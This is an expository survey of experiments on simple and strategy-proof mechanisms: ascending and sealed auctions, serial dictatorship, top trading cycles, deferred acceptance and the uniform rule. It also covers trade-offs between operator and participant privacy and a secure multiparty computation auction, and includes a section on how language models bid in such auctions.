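Suppose a bidder values an item at $3.50 in a sealed second-price auction. Bids are whole dollars from $0 to $7, and nobody wins if the highest bids tie. Her dominant bid is $4. To compare it directly with $7, she has to consider three cases, in which the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. In each case, bidding $7 wins at a loss, while bidding $4 does not win.

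Two neighbouring bids differ in only one case. A bid of $4 does better than $3 only if the highest rival bid is exactly $3, when it wins and gains $0.50. A bid of $5 gives a different result from $4 only if the highest rival bid is exactly $4, when it wins and loses $0.50. In general, for a bidder with value v, raising a bid from b to b + 1 changes her payoff by

v − b if the highest rival bid equals b, and by 0 otherwise.

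| Raising the bid | Only matters if the highest rival bid is | Change in payoff in that case |
|---|---|---|
| From $0 to $1 | $0 | +$3.50 |
| From $1 to $2 | $1 | +$2.50 |
| From $2 to $3 | $2 | +$1.50 |
| From $3 to $4 | $3 | +$0.50 |
| From $4 to $5 | $4 | −$0.50 |
| From $5 to $6 | $5 | −$1.50 |
| From $6 to $7 | $6 | −$2.50 |

Wherever the bidder starts, every worthwhile step takes her towards $4. She doesn't need to know what her rivals will bid, because her own value tells her whether a step could raise or lower her payoff, if it changes it at all.

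Zhang calls a mechanism local improvement solvable if participants always reach a dominant strategy, whatever strategy they start from, by repeatedly moving to a neighbouring strategy that is never worse and sometimes better. This condition implies ordinary strategy-proofness, because a chain of such improvements makes the final strategy at least as good as the first in every case. The reverse does not hold. For example, suppose a person with no rivals can choose 0, 1 or 2, with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2 respectively. Choosing 2 is dominant, but someone who starts at 0 and looks only at 1 will stay at 0.

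The criterion classifies some games more plausibly than Li's does. It counts the number-picking game as easy because every step up raises the payoff, even though the game is maximally complex by Nagel and Saitto's measure. It counts Sudoku as hard, although a puzzle with no opponents and no uncertainty meets even Pycia and Troyan's strictest standard. If a completed grid contains two wrong digits, correcting one still leaves a wrong solution, so comparing neighbouring grids does not guide the solver.

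An ascending auction presents bidders with exactly the comparisons in the table. When the price is $3, leaving and staying for one more step give different results only if the last rival leaves at $3, so the bidder has to decide whether $3 is a good price for something worth $3.50. The auction is also obviously strategy-proof. Li's experiment therefore changed both the order of moves and the way the choice is shown, and either could have produced the improvement.

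The passive clock distinguishes between the two theories because it takes a bid through the prices one by one without making truthful bidding obviously dominant. It produces half of the improvement, which Zhang attributes to the comparison between neighbouring bids. Zhang attributes the effect of seeing other bidders exit to learning that neither theory covers.

Zhang acknowledges a serious alternative to that reading. People see a passive clock only after they have bid, so it can help only from the next round onwards. They may have learned to compare neighbouring bids, or they may simply have learned from watching what happened to their own bid. Both explanations fit the delay of about one round. Zhang's account also doesn't explain why people in sealed auctions bid too much rather than too little.

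The criterion also depends on which strategies count as neighbours. The ascending auction passes if neighbours are exit prices one step apart, but fails if they are complete plans that differ in one decision. For example, the bidder with value $3.50 might plan to leave at $2 but to stay until $7 if she were still in at $3. If she changed only her decision at $2, she would follow the rest of this plan and could win at $6, more than her value. She would have to correct two decisions at once. Zhang's explanation therefore holds only if people in a clock auction think about exit prices rather than whole plans.

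Zhang's table of evidence includes two other auction results that neither theory fully explains. In the first, bidding did not change when a sealed second-price auction was described as a menu, in which rivals' bids set a price and the bidder's own bid determines only whether she buys at that price. Zhang expects this because the bidder still has to name one number, but a null result can have many causes. In the second, people in Ausubel's ascending auction for several identical units bid closer to their values when they could see rivals reduce their demand. They did so even though truthful bidding is then only an ex-post equilibrium and the information changes neither obviousness nor the comparison between neighbouring bids.

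### Language models in the same auctions

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested both formats on language models. Each auction had three bidders with independent values between $0 and $49. The clock didn't show when rivals left. Every auction was self-contained, so practice in earlier rounds could not explain any improvement.

The researchers chose four older or smaller models that understood the task but still made mistakes. The table shows the average of bid minus value. All the averages are negative, so the models tended to bid too little, whereas experienced human bidders tend to bid too much in the sealed format.

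| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, but the clock also removed most of the very large errors. Losing bidders left within about $0.33 to $1.16 of their value on average, and no model stayed in much past its value.

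The models wrote a short plan before each decision. In the sealed auction, the most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned to do this in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, so it hardly responded to the payment rule. In the clock auction, nearly all the plans were a simple rule for when to leave. Claude's exits were about equally accurate whether or not it wrote the rule down. This suggests that the format can guide a choice without a written explanation of why it is right, but the clock again combined live decisions with step-by-step comparisons, so their effects can't be separated.

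Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bid and changed only the accompanying text. The next table shows the average distance between bid and value, so overbids and underbids do not cancel out.

| Text added or changed | Average error without it | Average error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lays out what happens after winning and after losing | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Explains that the bid determines whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
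| Asks for the worst case for each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Describes the auction as a menu with a "price to win" | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |

Laying out the payoffs cut the average error by more than half without changing the order of moves. The models also read that their bid didn't set the price, so it isn't clear which part of the text helped. The first two improvements were statistically significant when treated as main comparisons, but narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold after correcting for all 20 texts the researchers tried.

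The request to consider worst cases comes closest to the reasoning in Li's definition. It raised the share of plans that mentioned a worst case from 2% to 43% but had no detectable effect on bids overall. This is consistent with Li, since worst-case reasoning identifies the truthful bid only on the live clock. The result shows that prompting bidders to reason this way does not replace using an auction in which such reasoning works.

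Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for school places, but the results do not show whether asking about one school at a time reduced mistakes. Models that submitted full rankings put between 1% and 8% of school pairs in the wrong order. In the sequential version, the operator asked whether a particular school was the student's favourite among those left, and the recorded error was zero for every model. But a student who says yes to the first question and gets a place has revealed no ranking of two schools, and the scoring counted this as no error even if the answer was false. When the researchers instead checked each informative decision, they found that Claude made 16 errors in 194 decisions (8.2%), Gemma made 3 errors in 210 (1.4%), and Gemini and GPT-4o made none. These rates cannot be compared directly with those for full rankings because they count wrong yes-or-no answers rather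 than misordered pairs.

More capable models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) missed their values by an average of only $0.03 in the ordinary sealed auction, and many of their plans contained a proof that truthful bidding was dominant. A change of wording could still mislead some of them. When the rules described a "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70, because it often worked out the correct bid for a first-price auction instead. Both GPT-5 models were unaffected. For bidders this capable, simplicity is not a reason to use a clock in a single-item auction, though privacy or credibility might be.

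### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Zhang has proposed a further test but has not yet run it. Bidders would each want at least two identical units, and none would see rivals reduce their demand. One group would submit sealed bids for each unit. Another would use Ausubel's auction and state how many units they wanted at each price. A third would use a "multi-account clock", in which each bidder says whether she still wants her last unit at the current price and, if not, whether she still wants the unit before it.

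Neither clock is obviously strategy-proof for these bidders. Suppose a bidder values her first unit at 60 and her second at 40, and the price is 30. If she gives up the second unit now, her rivals might all leave, and she could win the first for a gain of 30. If she keeps asking for both, she might end up with nothing. Li's theory therefore gives no reason to expect bidding to differ between the two clocks. Zhang predicts more truthful bidding on the multi-account clock, because each question involves only one pair of neighbouring bids. The test would show whether such questions help, but not whether obvious strategy-proofness helps further.

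An older experiment by Ronald Harstad (2000), described by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, gives some reason for doubt. In its sealed auctions, people marked each price on a list as acceptable or unacceptable, and the highest acceptable price became their bid. They tended to bid too little, and their bids varied widely. Practice with the list also helped people less in later second-price auctions than practice with an ascending auction did. So yes-or-no questions about prices are not enough by themselves, although a list shows all the prices at once and doesn't make people work through them in order.

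To separate all the explanations, an experiment would need at least four groups with the same values and the same rules for who wins and pays:

1. Bidders name a single sealed bid.
2. Bidders see one price at a time, from the lowest up, and say whether they would still be in. They give all their answers before the auction starts.
3. Bidders answer the same questions on a live clock that hides rivals' exits.
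4. Bidders use a live clock that shows rivals' exits.

Each person would take part in only one auction, so nobody could learn from earlier results. If the price-by-price answers were more accurate than the single bids, comparing neighbouring bids would have helped even without feedback or obvious strategy-proofness. If the live clock with hidden exits did better still, the most likely reason would be obvious strategy-proofness, because people would face the same questions in the same order in both formats. The difference between the two live clocks would measure the effect of seeing rivals leave. The experiment could then be repeated over ten rounds, with half of each group seeing results after each round and the rest seeing them only at the end. Comparing the two halves would show how much people learn from feedback.

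## Experiments on assigning objects, schools and shares

In the auction experiments, about half of the improvement came from watching the price rise, even when people had already committed to their bids. School places and shares of a workload have no price to display, so experiments on assigning them can show whether asking people for their preferences in steps helps without a rising price.

### Taking turns instead of ranking

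Li (2017) also tested serial dictatorship, in which participants, in order of priority, each receive their favourite remaining object. Groups of four divided four objects. Participants knew their own priority score, a whole number from 1 to 10, but not the others' scores. In one format they submitted rankings, and in the other they took turns choosing from what was left.

Zhang reports that 93% of games ended in the correct assignment when people took turns, compared with 64% when they submitted rankings. The last person in line has no real choice, so only three people in each game could make a mistake that changed the result. If they made such mistakes independently and equally often, each would choose wrongly about 2% of the time when taking turns and 14% when ranking.

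The most common mistake in the rankings was to swap the two best objects. Someone might do this to avoid wasting the top place on an object that others are likely to take. But the swap never helps, because the computer moves down the list when an object is already taken.

Taking turns changes several things at once. Each person sees what is left, makes one final choice, and doesn't need contingent reasoning. Li attributes the improvement to obvious strategy-proofness. Zhang points out that choosing from a menu, unlike submitting a full ranking, also makes people compare two objects directly.

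Bó and Hakimov tried to separate these explanations with their pick-an-object mechanisms, in which people pick from a menu but may lose their pick and have to choose again. They suspected people play better simply because picking one object is easier than ranking all of them. If so, people should also play better in these mechanisms, even where truthful play is not obviously dominant.

The participants were 296 students in Berlin, who played in groups of eight with eight objects. Each earned €22 for their favourite object and €3 less for each step down their ranking. For all 21 rounds, each student submitted full rankings, made tentative picks or used an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. The first 14 rounds used top trading cycles, in which people trade along closed loops, and the last seven used serial dictatorship. In the first seven rounds, students who ranked or picked objects had priorities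 for which no obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles exists. Those using the obviously strategy-proof mechanism had simpler priorities from the start.

The table shows how often people played truthfully and the average rank, in their true preferences, of the object they received, where 1 is their favourite.

| Rule | Measure | Full ranking | Tentative picks | Obviously strategy-proof |
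|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles, general priorities | Truthful play | 35% | 55% | Not possible |
| | Average place | 2.87 | 2.58 | Not possible |
| Top trading cycles, simpler priorities | Truthful play | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| | Average place | 2.43 | 2.19 | 2.34 |
| Serial dictatorship | Truthful play | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| | Average place | 2.49 | 2.35 | 2.37 |

The clearest evidence for asking for preferences in steps comes from top trading cycles with general priorities, where Li's standard of obvious strategy-proofness cannot be met. Letting participants make tentative picks raised truthful play by 20 percentage points. The comparison uses the first rounds participants played, so experience with other rules could not have caused the difference.

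In serial dictatorship, tentative picks made no significant difference to truthful play, while taking turns raised it to 98%. This counts against the idea that picking from a menu is enough to make people play truthfully. But the people who took turns had already played 14 rounds of another obviously strategy-proof mechanism. With tentative picks, someone with low priority might have to pick several times, and a single wrong pick counted as untruthful play.

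### What counts as a mistake

These rates of truthful play are hard to compare because the formats collect different amounts of information. A ranking of eight objects is truthful only if all eight are in the right order, whereas someone taking turns reveals only their favourite among the objects left. People choosing at random would submit a truthful ranking once in 40,320 attempts on average, but when taking turns they would choose truthfully about 34% of the time, averaged over menus that shrink from eight objects to one. Real participants don't choose at random, but only those who submit a full ranking can be counted as untruthful for being careless about the bottom of the list.

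Bó and Hakimov therefore repeated the comparison, checking each ranking only down to the object the person received. With general priorities, tentative picks still produced significantly more truthful play. With the simpler priorities, the difference was no longer significant, so the apparent gain there may be due to how they counted mistakes.

Li's comparison avoids this problem by counting correct assignments. With four people and four objects, random choices would produce the correct assignment in one game in 24, whether people ranked the objects or took turns.

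Even a fair count of mistakes may be a poor measure of how well people do. In serial dictatorship, 98% of choices were truthful when people took turns, against 75% of strategies with tentative picks, yet the objects they received were about equally good. Bó and Hakimov explain that some mistakes with tentative picks do no harm. Suppose a person likes A best but picks B, and someone with higher priority takes B. The first person then picks again and can still choose A if it is left. When people take turns, a wrong choice is final, so it always leaves the person who makes it worse off.

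Participants also got better objects when they made tentative picks than when they submitted rankings, although they played truthfully at almost the same rate. The average gain was 0.14 places in serial dictatorship, worth about €0.42 per person, and 0.29 places, or €0.87, in top trading cycles with general priorities. Individual losses can be larger than these averages, because one person's mistake often leaves a better object for someone else.

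### Steps that were harder to follow

Like Chew and Wang's version, the obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles starts by letting owners take their favourite object if they already hold it. Any other owner must turn down everything she holds and, if nobody else leaves first, name an object that belongs to someone else.

Bó and Hakimov found that people behaved truthfully 93% of the time when they could take their favourite at once, but only 56% of the time when they had to pass. The lower figure is no better than the rate with full rankings and significantly below the rate with tentative picks. This supports Pycia and Troyan's objection that an obviously dominant strategy can still be hard to recognise if it requires foresight. However, passing also required more correct answers, so some of the gap may come from having more chances to make a mistake.

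How a mechanism moves from one step to the next can matter more than whether it uses steps. *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026) compared two ways of reallocating objects ordered along a line, such as work shifts by time of day. Five people each started with one object, and they liked objects less the further those were from their favourite in either direction.

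One rule was top trading cycles. In its step-by-step version, everyone named an object, and those in a closed loop traded. Anyone whose choice had been taken then picked the nearest available object on one side of it or the other. The other rule, the Crawler, lets people trade only with their neighbours. In its step-by-step version, a person could keep her object or offer to swap it for the next one along. Once she had chosen a direction, she could only continue or stop. Moving towards her favourite was always safe, so truthful play was obviously dominant. In the ranking versions of both rules, a computer carried out the trades.

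Each of the four groups had 50 people and played the same 20 problems. Chernulich and colleagues chose problems where truthful play would give the same assignment under both rules. They scored assignments by how highly people ranked what they received, and measured efficiency as the group's total score divided by the score under truthful play.

| Rule | Format | Efficiency | Truthful first choice | Truthful throughout |
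|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | In steps | 93% | 94% | 63% |
| Crawler | Full ranking | 81% | 55% | 49% |
| Top trading cycles | In steps | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Top trading cycles | Full ranking | 86% | 69% | 66% |

Asking people in steps improved the Crawler but made top trading cycles worse. Chernulich and colleagues suggest that people benefited from the Crawler's simple choice between stopping and continuing. The Crawler's advantage over ranked top trading cycles is uncertain, because each group had only two sessions and the difference is no longer significant after allowing for similarities within sessions.

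The poor result for top trading cycles seems to conflict with the Berlin experiment, where tentative picks helped. The ranking task may explain part of the difference. Chernulich and colleagues accepted only rankings that fit the order of objects on the line, which leaves 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five objects. Students in Berlin had to rank eight objects with no such guide, so they had more to gain from a simpler task.

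### Learning from a rejected application

The evidence for asking in steps is more favourable with deferred acceptance, but feedback could also explain it. *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance* (Bó and Hakimov, 2019) compared full rankings with two versions in which students applied to one college at a time. In one version, students learned only whether a college had tentatively accepted them, while in the other they also saw each college's current cutoff.

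Both iterative versions produced stable assignments significantly more often than full rankings did, because more students followed the truthful strategy. Truthful play is a dominant strategy only in the version with rankings, so neither dominance nor obvious dominance can explain the improvement. Bó and Hakimov associate it with the feedback students received on their previous application. A student who skips her favourite college and is rejected elsewhere can see that her plan has failed and change it. According to Chernulich and colleagues, most of the gain came from making the process iterative, and less from showing the cutoffs.

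Feedback of this kind is not always enough. Both of Chernulich and colleagues' step-by-step mechanisms let people learn that the object they wanted had gone to someone else, but one had the best results of the four mechanisms and the other had the worst.

Other experiments on dynamic matching have also had mixed results. Flip Klijn, Joana Pais and Marc Vorsatz (2019) compared static and dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice. Bó and Hakimov describe the results as similar to their own, with more truthful play in the dynamic version. According to Chernulich and colleagues, Echenique and others (2016) found that people often skipped potential partners in a dynamic version and that only about half of the outcomes were stable.

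They also cite Gong and Liang (2025), who showed that a dynamic mechanism used in Chinese college admissions can handle complexity better than either deferred acceptance or the Boston mechanism, which makes each acceptance final immediately. This supports using a dynamic procedure in complicated markets, but it doesn't separate the effect of proceeding in steps from the effect of what applicants learn along the way.

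### Dividing 20 units in four ways

In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) tested feedback and sequence separately. Pairs of people had to divide 20 units, as two teaching assistants might divide 20 hours of tutoring. Each person had an ideal amount and earned 20 points for receiving it, minus one point for each unit above or below it.

The choice rule, known as the uniform rule, is strategy-proof. It gives both people 10 if neither wants more than 10 or neither wants less than 10. Otherwise, it compares the total they want with the 20 units available. If they want 17 and 5, the total is two units too high, so the person who wants 17 gets 15 and the other gets 5. If they want 3 and 13, the total is four units too low, so the person who wants 3 has to take 7 and the other gets 13.

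Brown and colleagues carried out this rule in four ways:

- Direct: both people report an amount simultaneously.
- Sequential: one person reports an amount, and the other sees it before replying.
- Obviously strategy-proof: both start with 10 and ask for one unit more, one unit less or no change. If they ask for opposite changes, the division keeps moving in that direction, one unit at a time, until somebody stops it or one person has nothing left.
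- Feedback: both report as in the direct mechanism, but during the reporting period each sees the amount the other has currently selected and what they would earn. They can change their reports freely, and only the final ones count.

In the sequential version, the person who reports first has no dominant strategy, because the other person might respond oddly. The obviously strategy-proof version meets Pycia and Troyan's one-step standard, so people need to plan only one move ahead.

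The 160 participants at Texas A&M University each used one mechanism for 12 rounds and were randomly rematched after each round. They could see their partner's ideal amount as well as their own. The table shows how often pairs reached the correct division, separating problems where it was 10 each from those where it was unequal.

| Mechanism | Correct when 10 each | Correct when unequal | Correct overall |
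|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 83% | 32% | 49% |
| Sequential | 66% | 48% | 54% |
| Obviously strategy-proof | 72% | 30% | 44% |
| Feedback | 92% | 65% | 74% |

Feedback increased the share of correct divisions by 25 percentage points over the direct mechanism, a highly significant difference. The sequential version increased it by five points, significant only at the 10% level, and did worse than the direct mechanism when the correct answer was 10 each. The obviously strategy-proof version did slightly, but not significantly, worse than the direct one overall.

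Direct games often ended with the correct division even when someone misreported. Both people reported truthfully in only 14% of direct games, but 49% of direct games ended correctly. When the correct division was 10 each, about 55% of all possible pairs of reports would have produced it, compared with 2% to 4% in the other problems.

The obviously strategy-proof mechanism failed because people had to make several right choices in a row. They made the right choice at 68% of their decision points, whereas only 35% of reports in the direct mechanism were truthful. But when the ideal amounts were 4 and 16, for example, truthful play required seven decisions.

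Once people were moving towards their ideal amount, they correctly continued more than 90% of the time. But only 57% of opening choices were right, and people who had reached their ideal amount stopped only 61% of the time. An unequal division is possible only if both people choose a direction at the start. If their opening choices were independent, both would be right in only about a third of games, before counting later mistakes. Brown and colleagues also note that this mechanism often removes the lucky combinations of untruthful reports that still produce a good outcome under the direct mechanism.

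Pycia and Troyan's theory did receive some support at individual decision points. People were about four percentage points more likely to make the right choice when it required no planning than when it required looking one move ahead. This difference was significant only at the 10% level and was too small to offset the accumulated mistakes.

Brown and colleagues attribute the success of feedback to two effects. The amounts people selected during the reporting period became better predictors of their final reports, so their partners could respond to a visible number instead of guessing. In the feedback version, 88% of final reports were the best reply to the partner's report, compared with 71% in the direct version. The second person in the sequential version, who knew the partner's report for certain, gave the best reply 86% of the time.

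Changes in the partner's selection also made the advantage of honesty easier to see. An untruthful report may do as well as the truth against one number, but it is less likely to keep doing so as the number changes. In 73% of cases in the feedback version, the truthful report was the only one that was best against every number the partner had shown. This was true in only 13% of cases for the second person in the sequential version, who saw a single fixed number. With feedback, 50% of reports were truthful, compared with 37% among those second movers. The two effects reinforce each other, because a pair reaches the correct division whenever one person is truthful and the other gives a best reply.

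The sequential version had only part of this advantage, because only the second person could reply to a known number. The first person's reports were further from their ideal amount, on average, than reports in the direct version, but better replies by the second person slightly more than made up for this.

The feedback result needs testing with more people, since only 24 participants in two sessions used that version. Brown and colleagues expect feedback to work in larger groups too, because participants would still have concrete information to respond to, but they expect the sequential version's small advantage to fade. They also cite an experiment by Daniel Stephenson (2022) in which similar feedback improved play in school choice mechanisms.

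Feedback could work less well where people have a reason to mislead each other. A truthful final report is always best, but a person's earlier selections may influence their partner's final report. Random rematching gave the Texas participants little chance to coordinate a bluff. Brown and colleagues mention that school authorities in Wake County, North Carolina, and Inner Mongolia have given applicants similar feedback. High schools in Inner Mongolia reportedly organised bluffs of this kind.

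## Privacy from the operator against privacy from other participants

In the Texas experiment, people did best when they could see what their partner had selected. Such feedback gives participants information about each other, and some may mind that more than revealing information to the operator. A firm bidding for a contract might trust the authority with its costs but want to hide them from competitors. *Private From Whom?*, by Eric Gao and Eric Tang, shows that protecting participants' privacy from the operator often reveals information about them to one another. If an operator asks only the questions it needs, participants can infer something about the others from the questions they receive.

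### What bidders can infer

Gao and Tang assume, as Akbarpour and Li do, that each bidder sees only its own exchanges with the operator, whether it wins, and what it pays.

In the running example, with values of 90, 60 and 40, the equilibrium bids under the first-price rule are 60, 40 and about 27. In the sealed version, the operator can work out all three values from the bids, while the losers learn only that somebody bid more. In the descending version, the operator doesn't learn the losers' exact values, but both losers see the price stop at 60 and can infer that the winner's value is 90.

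Under the second-price rule, the operator of the ascending auction doesn't learn the winner's exact value. The losers learn no more than they would in the sealed auction, as long as the operator hides exits and doesn't tell bidders who have left how the auction continued. The winner learns that her strongest rival's value is 60, but she would learn this from the price in either format.

If the bidder with value 40 comes last in line, the ascending-join auction hides his exact value from the operator, because the operator questions him only after another bidder has dropped out. But the operator first asks him whether his value is above 60, so he can infer that one rival's value is exactly 60 and the other's is at least 60.

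The table summarises the five cases, ignoring ties.

| Auction | Operator learns about the 90, 60 and 40 bidders | 90 bidder learns | 60 bidder learns | 40 bidder learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | 90; 60; 40 | Both rivals are below 90 | Top rival is above 60 | Top rival is above 40 |
| Descending first-price | 90; below 90; below 90 | Both rivals are below 90 | Top rival is at 90 | Top rival is at 90 |
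| Sealed second-price | 90; 60; 40 | Top rival is at 60 | Top rival is above 60 | Top rival is above 40 |
| Ascending, exits hidden | At least 60; 60; 40 | Top rival is at 60 | Top rival is above 60 | Top rival is above 40 |
| Ascending-join, 40 bidder last | At least 60; 60; at most 60 | Top rival is at 60 | Top rival is above 60 | One rival is at 60, the other at least 60 |

These comparisons depend on what the operator publishes. If it announced the winning price, the losers in a sealed first-price auction could also infer the value of 90, so the descending auction would reveal no more about the winner than the sealed one. Secrecy can also make an auction harder to play. In the Berlin experiment, almost 40% of the ascending clock's advantage came from showing bidders their rivals' exits, which an operator must hide to keep the losers' values private from other bidders.

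### When the two kinds of privacy conflict

Gao and Tang's theorem covers any choice rule f that meets a certain condition. There must be a participant i with two possible types, θᵢ and θᵢ′, and two possible combinations of the others' types, θ₋ᵢ and θ₋ᵢ′, for which:

1. f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), so i's type makes no difference in the first situation.
2. f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) and f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ′) look the same to i, even if they differ for somebody else.
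3. f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ′) ≠ f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ′), so i's type does make a difference in the second situation.

The theorem is that no fixed series of private questions can then both keep the operator from learning anything unnecessary about i and keep participants from learning anything about each other beyond what they can infer from their own type and result.

The bidder with value 40 in the first-price auction meets the condition. The operator may need to know whether his value is 40 or 70, depending on his top rival's value. If the rival's value is 90, the bidder loses either way, so the operator doesn't need to know. If it is 60, he would lose with 40 but win with 70, so the operator must find out. With a value of 40, he loses in both cases and sees the same result. If the operator asks him only when it needs to, he can tell the cases apart by whether he is asked. If it always asks, it sometimes learns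 something it didn't need.

The Corners Lemma is used to test for contextual privacy by checking for cases where three of four outcomes are identical. Here, two of them only have to look the same to one participant, so the conflict extends to the first-price rule, even though the descending auction is contextually private.

In a second-price auction, the conflict also arises because losers can affect a price they never see. Suppose the bidder with value 90 is sure to win, and a second bidder's value is either 40 or 50. If the third bidder's value is 60, the price is 60 in both cases. If it is 45, the price is 45 or 50, so the operator must know which value the second bidder has. To avoid giving losers any extra information, the operator must learn every loser's exact value, as it does in the ascending auction.

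The theorem also applies outside auctions. In a serial dictatorship, suppose the second person in line likes B best and A second. If she chooses in turn and finds A gone, she knows the first person took it. If everyone submits a ranking instead, she learns only that she got B, but the operator learns that she prefers B to A even if A was never available to her.

### The Privacy Frontier

The two goals conflict, so Gao and Tang compare protocols by what the operator and each bidder can learn. A protocol is on the Privacy Frontier if no other protocol for the same choice rule lets one of them learn less without letting another learn more.

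For the first-price rule, both the sealed and the descending auctions lie on the frontier. For the second-price rule, the ascending auction lies on the frontier but the sealed auction does not, because the ascending auction reveals less to the operator and no more to the bidders. A designer who cared only about privacy would therefore have no reason to prefer the sealed second-price auction. For this rule, the November 2025 version of the paper also places the ascending-join auction on the frontier, but the conclusion of the October 2026 revision lists only the ascending auction.

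The revision explains why the two sealed auctions differ. When each participant answers only one question, the protocol is on the frontier exactly when everything the operator learns about a participant might have affected the outcome, as far as that participant can tell from her own result. A bidder who loses the first-price auction with a value of 40 can't rule out that he would have won with a value of 70, so the operator couldn't leave out the question that separates 40 from 70 without giving him a clue about his rivals. But a winner who pays 60 in the second-price auction knows she would have had the same result with a value of 80, so the operator could have left out the question that separates her value from 80 without telling her anything new.

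### Designs that mix the two protections

A seller using the first-price rule can combine the descending and sealed formats. In Gao and Tang's descending-then-sealed auction, the price falls to a chosen level, and if nobody has called by then, everyone submits a sealed bid. Suppose the switch comes at a price of 50. The bidder with a value of 90 calls at 60, so the auction ends as an ordinary descending auction would. If her value were 72, she would plan to bid 48, and nobody would call before the switch. The operator would then learn all three values, but the losers would know only that they had lost and that nobody's value was above 75.

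A lower switching price protects bidders from the operator more often, but it also exposes the winner to her rivals more often. This design could suit a seller whose high-value bidders are likely to return, since those bidders have more to fear from an operator that remembers their values. Low-value bidders may worry more about rivals they will compete with after the auction.

The descending-holdout auction protects one chosen bidder from the operator. Everyone else submits a sealed bid, and the operator then offers the chosen bidder a falling price that stops at the highest of those bids. Suppose the bidders' values are 90, 60 and 40, and the chosen bidder is the one with value 40. The sealed bids are then 90 and 60, and his price stops at 90 without his accepting it. The operator learns only that his value is below 90. The chosen bidder can infer that the winner's value is 90, but the bidder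 with value 60 can't.

Both designs lie on the frontier, but Gao and Tang take the bids as given, and bidders who care about privacy might bid differently. If the winner of a descending auction waits longer to call, she learns more about how low her rivals' values are, while they infer a lower value for her. Gao and Tang suggest that this could push prices down. For strategy-proof rules, they claimed in the 2025 version that truthful answers were dominant, but in the revision they guarantee only that truthful answers are an ex-post equilibrium.

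Whether privacy from the operator or from other participants matters more depends on how the bids could be used after the auction. In a one-off procurement auction, the buyer may have no further use for the bids, but rivals could learn from them how efficient a firm's technology is. In repeated advertising auctions, the operator can use past bids to set future minimum prices, as Texas alleged Google did.

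Bidders can also gain a great deal from information about rivals during an auction. In a 2006 American spectrum auction, the bidder SpectrumCo used early bids to estimate its rivals' budgets and predict which licences would sell cheaply. Gao and Tang cite an analysis that found SpectrumCo paid over $1.1 billion less than it would have at its competitors' average price.

### Sealed reports that no single organisation can read

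These conflicts arise because the operator's questions depend on what other people have said. Collecting all the answers in sealed envelopes and opening only some doesn't avoid the problem if the operator returns the unopened envelopes to prove that it hasn't read them. In a first-price auction, the losers can then see that the operator stopped at 60, so they learn as much as they would in a descending auction. Any proof that shows people exactly what the operator learned about them can reveal information about others in this way.

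Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate the result together from coded reports that none of them can read alone. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe what they believe was the method's first large practical use, a Danish auction of sugar beet contracts in January 2008.

Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed sugar beets, had contracts with several thousand farmers. After the European Union cut its support for production, farmers needed a market where they could trade these contracts. Each farmer would state how much they wanted to buy or sell at each possible price, and trade would take place at the price where supply met demand. But the bids would reveal how productive a farm was, and Danisco could use this when it renegotiated the contracts. Danisco still had to be involved in the auction, because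 it administered the contracts and held some as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy to run the auction would have been very expensive.

Danisco, the growers' association and the research project therefore ran the auction jointly. Their system split every number into three shares. For example, two farmers might want to buy 60 and 40 tons at some price. The first farmer's computer picks a random number, say 7, and adds it to 60 once, twice and three times to get the shares 67, 74 and 81. The second farmer's computer picks 5, which gives 45, 50 and 55. Each organisation gets one share from each farmer and adds the two together.

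| | First organisation | Second organisation | Third organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 60 | 67 | 74 | 81 |
| Share of 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Sum | 112 | 124 | 136 |

The sums rise by 12 each time, so the total demand is 112 − 12 = 100. The organisations can work this out without learning either farmer's number. The real system also replaced each share with its remainder after division by a large prime number, so that a single share revealed nothing about the original number.

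To find the price, the organisations compared total supply with total demand at the middle of the price list, then at the middle of the half that had to contain the price, and so on. With 4,000 possible prices, this took about 12 comparisons. They could safely see the result of each comparison, because anyone who knew the final price could work out the results. At the end they learned the price and how much each farmer would trade at it. The 1,229 bidders transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights.

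The method relied on the organisations not colluding, since any two could have combined their shares and read every bid. Bogetoft and colleagues also assumed that all three would follow the procedure. They report that none of the organisations seriously suspected the others of planning an attack, and that none wanted the responsibility of holding the bids.

In a simpler system, one organisation could have shuffled the coded bids and passed them to another to decode. That would have hidden who made each bid, but not how much farmers as a group would trade at other prices. A monopolist could use that information to set its terms. With the full method, nobody had to decide how sensitive the information was.

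### Keeping the operator's rules secret

Cryptography can also protect the operator's secrets from participants. A seller's minimum price may reveal what the item cost her, but if she keeps it secret, she could change it after seeing the bids. In *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) recount how Goethe tried to solve this problem when selling a poem. He gave his secret minimum price to his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher.

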